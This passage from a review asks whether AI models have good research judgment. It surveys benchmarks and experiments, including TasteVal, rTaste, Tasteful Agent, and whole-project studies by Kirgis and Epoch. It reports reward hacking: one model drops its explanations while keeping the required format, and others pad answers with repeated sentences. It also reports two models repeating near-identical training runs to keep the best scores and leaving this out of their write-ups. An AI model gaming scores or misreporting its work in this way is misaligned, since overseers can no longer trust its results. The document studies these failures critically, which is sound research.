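
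To test whether the histories were useful, Gong, Gu and colleagues showed a model the first one, two or three decisions in a project and asked it to predict the next. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched what the researchers had done. The predictions averaged 1.33 both without help and with general lessons drawn from finished papers, but 1.62 with lessons drawn from code histories. When the team shuffled each project's decisions before drawing the lessons, the average fell to 1.35, so most of the benefit came from the order in which people had made their choices.

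A small model trained directly, with similarity to the researchers' next decision as the reward, improved its score from 1.20 to 1.51. This reward teaches the model to imitate researchers whether or not they chose well. If a team spent a month on an approach that failed, the model is still rewarded for predicting that the team would try it. The labels for abandoned decisions could support a harder test, in which a model must predict which decisions researchers will later abandon.

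Code histories still leave out ideas that researchers rejected before writing code, and they rarely explain why someone gave up on an approach. *IdeaTrail* (2026) fills such gaps artificially by working backwards from a finished paper to steps that could plausibly have led to it. A model then checks that the early steps don't reveal the outcome. This method can produce examples for papers with no surviving record, but it can't recover a failure that nobody wrote down.

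### Do models choose as researchers do?

For research that has neither a benchmark nor a long citation record to predict, researchers have tested whether models make the same choices as people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety at Anthropic. A Claude model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

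At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For these pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

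The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored close to 50%, including some of the best at other work. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, unlike the models that did worse with explanations.

Part of Fable 5's remaining weakness comes from a specific bias. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to prefer the proposal in those 18 pairs that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. A developer may be able to correct such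 a bias without teaching the model much about research.

The test also leaves out the hardest choices. Baig and colleagues needed a reliable answer key, so they discarded the pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. Continental drift in 1930, when geologists still disagreed about it, would probably have been excluded. A model could therefore match the researchers on every remaining pair and still be no help when experts disagree.

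Models may also miss basic faults in a proposal. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used reviewers' scores to test whether models could recognise sound methods. According to *IdeaTaste*, the models rated unsound ideas as sound.

*IdeaTaste* compares what models propose with what a research community does next. Agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI. A language model then checked how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals. The proposals overlapped with the papers only 18% as much as the papers overlapped with one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same solutions. For example, one human team reduced the time a model takes to load its components by retraining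 the part that selects them. An agent working on the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which components it would need next.

Because a proposal can differ from a paper's solution without being worse, eleven reviewers compared 96 proposals with 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the papers an average of 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals with no counterpart among the papers scored lowest, at 47, so they were more likely to be weak ideas than good ones that people had overlooked. But researchers had usually seen their results before writing the papers, while the agents had to propose research without trying it. The six models were also mostly small or inexpensive.

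Matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Training a model only to match what people publish next might therefore make its proposals more familiar without making them better.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) described 19 recent projects to eight models and asked them to choose the next step from pairs of options. In each of the 80 pairs, one option came from the project researchers' own suggestions for future work and the other from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' suggestion as the correct answer. Depending on the model, the models chose it whichever option came first in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. In a small pilot, people chose it 61% of the time.

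The pilot used only 23 of the pairs and showed each person only one order, which is an easier standard. A model whose answer changes with the order would agree with the authors half the time if it saw one order at random. By that standard, the best model would have scored about 75%. The people and the model answered different sets of questions, so this doesn't show that the model has better judgment than people. People also disagreed with the authors in 39% of their answers, which suggests that many of these questions have more than one reasonable answer.

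### Learning the fashion

Citations measure popularity as well as merit. Researchers cite useful work, but they also favor work by well-known people, in prestigious journals, or on popular topics. A model that learns to predict citations may therefore learn to recommend whatever is already fashionable.

The problem can be worse when a score combines several proxies. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each paper an "Academic Taste Index" from 0 to 100. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's prestige 15.3%, the number of authors and countries involved 10.1%, and the number and variety of references 11.8%. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity had one author and no references, so it would presumably do badly on the last two, which make up more than a fifth of the index. Gao and colleagues chose the weights partly by how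 well each quality predicted citations and journal prestige, which makes the index even more dependent on those two proxies.

Fashion affects benchmark results less, because a method's score doesn't depend on how many people like it. But someone first has to choose the benchmark. A model trained on the methods that scored best can help choose between two methods for an agreed goal, but it is much less useful for deciding which goal to pursue.

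### Exploiting the judge's errors

A judge that is accurate on ordinary papers may fail on ideas from a proposer that has learned to score well with it. Suppose one idea in 500 is worthless but has a quality that makes the judge score it above all the others. If a laboratory generates ten ideas and picks the highest-scoring one, there is a 2% chance that it is worthless in this way. If the laboratory generates 1,000 ideas, the chance is 86%. Searching more makes a worthless pick more likely, even though the judge's accuracy on a typical idea hasn't changed. Training a proposer on the judge's scores is more dangerous still, because rewarding a worthless idea makes similar ideas more common.

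Mule and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they trained a model to explain its predictions, giving most of the reward for the right answer and a little for using the required format. Partway through training, the model stopped giving explanations but kept the format, so it still collected the full reward. When they added a penalty for short responses, it began repeating three or four sentences to fill the space. They could see this by reading the output. It would be much harder to notice that a proposer had learned to write ideas that only sound important.

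Tong and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different models as judges in the final comparison, since a trick that works on one may not work on another. But language models share many errors, so their agreement is only partial protection. A laboratory could also test some of the winning ideas experimentally and retrain the judge on the results. That would be safer, but it would bring back the slow and expensive checks that the judge was supposed to replace.

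### When past taste stops working

A deeper objection is that an idea's value may depend on things that haven't happened yet. In his interview with Patel, Tao gives the example of the decimal system, which is extremely useful even though ten isn't a special number. Much of its value comes from everyone else using it. He thinks the transformer may be similar. If another design had been the first to handle language well, researchers might have made that one the standard. He therefore doubts that anyone can grade an achievement objectively without considering its past and future, and says reinforcement learning may never work for grading achievements as it does for "much more localized problems".

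Tao's point applies most strongly to citations, because a paper gains more of them when people adopt its method, whatever their reasons. A widely used judge could also make its own predictions come true. If laboratories funded only the ideas it predicted would succeed, those ideas would attract researchers and citations, and the next judge would be trained on records that seem to confirm the first judge's predictions.

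Nielsen's objection, that fields get stuck where the old heuristics fail, would apply even if the records measured merit perfectly. Henri Poincaré may have got stuck this way. He had the main principles of special relativity before Einstein did, but in 1909 he was still explaining the shortening of moving objects as the effect of a force. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré's great expertise made it harder for him to give up the older explanation. A model trained on the successes of nineteenth-century physics might have had the same difficulty.

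High scores on thousands of ordinary papers don't resolve this objection. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 involves an idea that succeeds by breaking an established rule of thumb. A judge that got all of these wrong would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, so it could still score above 80% while rejecting every idea of the kind that ended the ether theory.

Patel answers that it might be enough to build in the tastes that good scientists shared, such as a preference for simple explanations. The citation judge's results give this some support, since training on computer science alone also improved its predictions in mathematics and physics. But it may only have learned what researchers across these fields like to cite.

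The historical evidence is also mixed. The economist John Maynard Keynes studied Newton's unpublished papers and found his work on alchemy and theology as careful and methodical as the *Principia*. Newton wrote most of it during the same 25 years as his mathematical work. The same habits of mind produced a lasting theory of motion and gravity but almost nothing of scientific value in alchemy or theology. Kepler's love of harmony likewise led him to both lasting ideas and ideas of little scientific value within astronomy.

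Shared preferences could still be useful for AI research. If most progress in the field comes from small steps, as Anthropic argues, a judge that chooses slightly better among familiar kinds of ideas could save a lot of computing power, even if it never recognises a new paradigm. Nielsen's objection matters more once small steps stop producing gains.

Researchers could test the two views by training a model only on text from before a major change of opinion. For example, they could train it on text written up to 2005 and ask whether neural networks or their rivals deserved more investment. The model would have to favour neural networks without also favouring approaches that looked equally promising and later failed. Success across many fields would be good evidence for Patel's view. But earlier cutoff dates leave less text for training, and the most famous choices come from the periods with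 the least surviving text.

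## How models' research judgment fares when the experiments are run

Finding out whether a research idea works requires testing it, because citation counts, journal tiers and expert preferences only show what people thought of it. Several groups have now tested ideas that AI models proposed or chose. The models' judgment ranged from better than human experts' to no better than guessing, and it was best when they could run an experiment, see a score and adjust their plans within hours.

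### Directing experiments with quick results

A model may do well on a research task because it chooses good experiments or because it writes good code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these abilities by dividing the work between two AI agents. The model under test, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but it can't write or run the code. A second agent, the Coder, does that and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer.

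The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor common in data centres. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to direct the same Coder under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

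The main measure, the compute multiplier, is how much computing a model's judgment saves. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a final score and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours with a score the expert had passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

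The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure, because a model's multiplier often varies by a factor of ten or more between tasks.

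The best models' final scores show no such acceleration. They have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. Both trends can be right if the last gains in a long run take the most time. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours, reaching 95% of their final score by hour 20 and spending the rest on the last 5%. A model that finishes at 95% of the expert's final score has a multiplier of 0.5. A model that matches the expert's final score has a multiplier of 1, so improving the final score by about 5% doubles the multiplier.

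The 3-month doubling is therefore good evidence that models are getting faster at reaching results experts could also reach, but much weaker evidence that they are finding better solutions at an accelerating rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, and the Researcher never has to decide which problem is worth solving. To see how much the score matters, they withheld it on four of the tasks, telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed and leaving it to find its own way of measuring progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantages the models because the experts had seen their scores. But a loss of about half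 is what one would expect if the models depend heavily on quick feedback.

A model with web access also classified 540 of the submitted solutions by how far they departed from published methods. None had a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known methods. So the tasks apparently don't require invention, and they can't show whether models are capable of it.

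The experts still handled noise better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Skipping these checks does little harm when the score has little noise, but it could mislead a laboratory whose experiments are noisier.

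A model could save even more computing if it could predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after showing them the earlier experiments in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about 2030. This is the most direct measurement of whether a model's judgment can replace running an experiment, and it suggests that models' predictions can't yet replace even quick experiments.

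Forecasts of recursive self-improvement are very sensitive to estimates of how fast models' research judgment improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their 3-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, its probability that improving research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgment improves as fast in a leading laboratory's research, where experiments are slow and enormous, as it does on tasks that fit on one processor.

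### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a project but still come before any result. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make such decisions, using records from January to March 2026 of its own researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the first model's suggested step was better than the researcher's.

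Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points.

Anthropic chose moments when it knew the researcher could have done better, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher chooses well in 90 of 100 decisions and a model in only 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will choose well on about seven of the researcher's ten bad decisions, so it would win about 70% of the time in a test restricted to those ten, even though it makes three times as many mistakes overall. Anthropic itself says that the comparison is not like for like, and presents the researcher's choice as a yardstick for comparing models over time.

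The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, but it depends on the judge. The judge, also a Claude model, had a record of what followed from the researcher's step but had to predict where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody carried it out. A newer model might also win partly by suggesting steps that another Claude model tends to rate highly.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choices where the outcomes of both options are on record. Some come from two attempts by AI agents at the same task, which were alike until they took different directions and one succeeded while the other failed. Others come from a single attempt in which an agent went wrong, backed out and then succeeded another way. The paper turns these choices into 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research. A model reads the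 record up to the decision and chooses between the two directions. As with the citation judge, the model must choose correctly with the options shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 14 models, at 59.7%. The questions are probably harder than typical decisions, because Pan and colleagues discarded any that every model on a panel could answer without reading the record. The right choice was usually clear in hindsight, since two people who reviewed a sample of 100 questions and knew the outcomes almost always agreed with the recorded answer when they had a clear preference.

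Questions were harder when more work was needed to produce the deciding evidence. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when the record already contained a fact that ruled out one direction, but 21.0%, about what guessing would achieve, when the evidence would appear only after substantial further work. The categories are approximate because a language model that knew the right answers sorted the questions, but the drop is very large.

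Thinking longer made little difference. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.2 percentage points and raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the questions whose evidence lay furthest ahead, and they did worst on those questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the models recognised the hard choices but lacked the information to decide them.

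On the TasteVal tasks, by contrast, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose when it reasoned more. A version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what result would make it stop an experiment. A model that will soon see results can use extra thought to plan for them, while one that has to choose once, without seeing any, can only rework what it already knows.

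Pan and colleagues then tried to train better judgment using hindsight. They gave one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, a description of the direction that had worked and asked it to write out its reasoning. They trained a second copy to produce the same reasoning without the description. On software questions from tasks it had never seen, the second copy's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

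The trained model's better choices also improved an agent's work. On 41 unseen software tasks, the agent solved 14.6% by itself, 33.7% with the model's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always correct. But the advice was unusually easy to use, because earlier attempts at the same tasks had already shown which decisions mattered and supplied two options for each, one of which had worked. On a new research problem, nobody would know in advance which decisions will matter. Pan and colleagues also didn't compare the model's advice with advice chosen at random, so some of the gain may come from alerting the agent to the decision.

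Even so, the experiment shows that a project's results can improve judgment when they come too late to help the project itself. The outcomes of finished work supplied the labels, so no person labelled the questions or wrote explanations of the right answers. Late verification was useful in the same way in human science, where researchers learned from how earlier projects turned out.

### Proposing and ranking experiments

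In all these tests, someone else supplied the problem or the options, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let models choose what to investigate. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticised and selected the proposals. For each experiment, the models set a threshold that the result should pass and gave a probability that it would. They also ranked each set of five by how much the experiments were worth pursuing.

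A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. Laboratories usually run only their favourites, so they don't find out what the rejected ideas would have shown. Trying every idea was possible here because the experiments were small, each limited to 45 minutes on one processor. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team.

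Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two other AI judges searched the literature for close prior work. They found 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. About two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. About 44% matched an experiment that a model had listed as an obvious follow-up after reading only the paper.

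The agents also converged on the same ideas. One of the papers proposed a faster way for a language model to produce text and included an argument that the method was correct. The four larger models, each working both alone and as a team of copies, all proposed the same check of that argument as their first experiment. It may well have been a good check, but the eight agents produced only one idea for a first experiment. Teams produced 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments out of five than single agents did, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52, so it isn't clear that working in teams helped.

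Kanke scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always giving the general rate at which results passed their thresholds, so their forecasts had some predictive value. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about equally well. Searching the literature and designing the experiment hadn't measurably improved the agents' forecasts.

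The rankings were even less useful. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five, but taking the experiment that the agent had written first worked about as well. Agents tended to write obvious experiments first and rank the list in roughly the order they had written it. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of cases and their last choices in 29%, so the rankings also favoured experiments that were likely to turn out as planned.

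Favoring experiments that are likely to succeed can be a mistake, because an experiment can be worth running even if it fails. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Whether an experiment passed also depended on how strict a threshold the agent had set. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about how a model's own errors affect it, and the AI reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A training scheme that rewarded agents for passing their own thresholds would teach them to set low ones.

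Models supplied all the labels in Kanke's study, and two of the three auditors were also being tested. The study didn't include a human comparison, so people might rank such experiments no better. Still, it shows that producing worthwhile experiments and knowing which of them to run are different abilities, and current models seem better at producing them.

### Ideas that lost their advantage

Human experts can misjudge untested ideas too. In an earlier study, researchers in language processing rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas from the two sources to carry out. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

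*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score.

| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments were run, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though this difference is small enough to be chance. Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the researchers had made the ideas worse by changing them. Reviewers can only speculate about whether a proposal will work until they see the results.

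The human ideas kept almost the same average scores on three of the four qualities after the experiments were run, so reviewers had been too generous to the AI ideas in particular. Those ideas apparently had features that experts associate with good research without being as good as they looked. Judges trained on citations or on experts' preferences may make the same mistake, because they learn mostly from human work, where a promising description and a good result may go together more often than they do in a model's proposals.

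The AI ideas came from a 2024 system, and current models may do better. Kanke's agents, for example, produced many experiments that held up when run. But anyone who wants to show that newer ideas hold up will have to run the experiments, because the original ratings didn't reveal the problem.

### Whole research projects

A whole project requires a model to make many such choices in sequence and decide when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the examples it was given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper.

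The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature searches and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

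The logs show that the agents failed mainly in deciding what to do after a setback.

- They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- They rarely started again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then, with about 110 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed.
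- They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.
- They lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The agents' responses to criticism are especially relevant to whether judgment can replace slow checks. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that had no information about how the agent had produced it. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later identified. This feedback was useful and arrived within minutes, but the agents didn't act on its main point. Instead, they added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but uninteresting.

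Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can recognise weak research better than they can produce strong research, developers might be able to train an agent by rewarding it for satisfying the reviewer. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. A reviewer used for training would also have to accept good papers, and nobody has shown that these reviewers would.

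The study's sample is very small. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the papers with negative results. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges. To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days instead of leaving money unspent, but its experiments were still too small and its paper made no new contribution.

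*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a definite score, in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Their methods were judged against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times as much as an attempt in TasteVal.

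By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded changes outside the task. The method also seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping those that happened to score highest. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, with no improvement in the method. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeated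 runs at all. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of handing it to models.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched the human method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So a shortage of original ideas isn't the only obstacle. A model can also abandon a correct idea because early results are poor, as most researchers did with neural networks.

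### Why the results differ

The tests differ in what models could see before they had to choose, and in much else.

| What the models had to do | Feedback before the choice | Strongest models tested | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experiments on a set problem | A score after each experiment | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 8 tasks |
| Suggest a researcher's next step | Earlier work in the session | Mythos Preview | 129 moments |
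| Choose between two directions | Earlier work on the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | 502 choices |
| Rank their own experiments | None | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 415 experiments from 7 papers |
| Propose ideas for people to carry out | None | A 2024 system | 43 researchers |
| Answer an open research question | Their own experiments and AI reviews | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 questions |
| Invent a training method | Scores from training runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 | 1 human method |

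Part of the explanation must be that the more encouraging tests used newer models, since Opus 5.5 is more capable than any model in the two studies of whole projects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A failure from July 2026 may be weak evidence of what models released in November can do.

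But the use of newer models can't explain everything. Both of Opus 4.8's papers were clear rejections, yet its multiplier in TasteVal was 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to that of the best human experts at choosing experiments on a set problem. It did about equally well when it also wrote the code. Similarly, Opus 5.5 had the best multiplier in TasteVal, but Kanke's reviewers counted only 10 of its experiments as non-obvious and beyond the original paper, compared with 42 each for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Experimenting efficiently and finding something worth testing seem to be partly separate skills.

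The human standards also differ. Experts in TasteVal had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, on problems that were new to them. The other two comparisons used the work of people who had spent far longer on their projects, which had turned out well enough to become strong papers. Many human teams would also fail to match a published invention on a first attempt. Epoch's test therefore shows that the models fell far short of the best human work, but it doesn't show that they fell far short of a typical researcher.

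Feedback explains more of the difference, especially combined with how far ahead a model has to judge. Suppose a project involves ten choices between two directions, and a model is right 75% of the time. If an experiment exposes each wrong choice at once, the model makes 2.5 mistakes on average, switches direction each time, and finishes after 12 or 13 experiments instead of ten. If nothing reveals a mistake until the end, the chance that all ten choices were right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The second case assumes that the model stays 75% accurate when it has to judge far ahead, but Pan and colleagues found that accuracy then fell to the level of guessing.

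Feedback isn't enough either. The models in Epoch's test had scores and the agents writing papers had critical reviews, but both groups used this feedback badly. Some chased random variation, and others revised their wording instead of their research. These tasks also required a new idea, whereas models could do well in TasteVal by combining known methods skilfully.

These results suggest that models' judgment can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory has to run but can't yet replace them. Where experiments are quick, models already do this better than experts. If questions that are slow to answer make up a large part of AI research, speeding up the rest will have a limited effect on the whole, by Amdahl's law, and none of these studies measures how large that part is. The studies also don't test the kind of choice the objection from history depends on, where scientists backed a theory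 years before the decisive evidence. Even the most distant evidence in Pan and colleagues' questions appeared within a single agent's attempt at a task.

Training models on how past research choices turned out could extend that range, but only as fast as the outcomes arrive. A laboratory that runs thousands of day-long projects at once can learn within days which early choices worked. When a choice takes a year to show results, the laboratory has to wait a year for the first ones, and by then it may be building a different kind of model.
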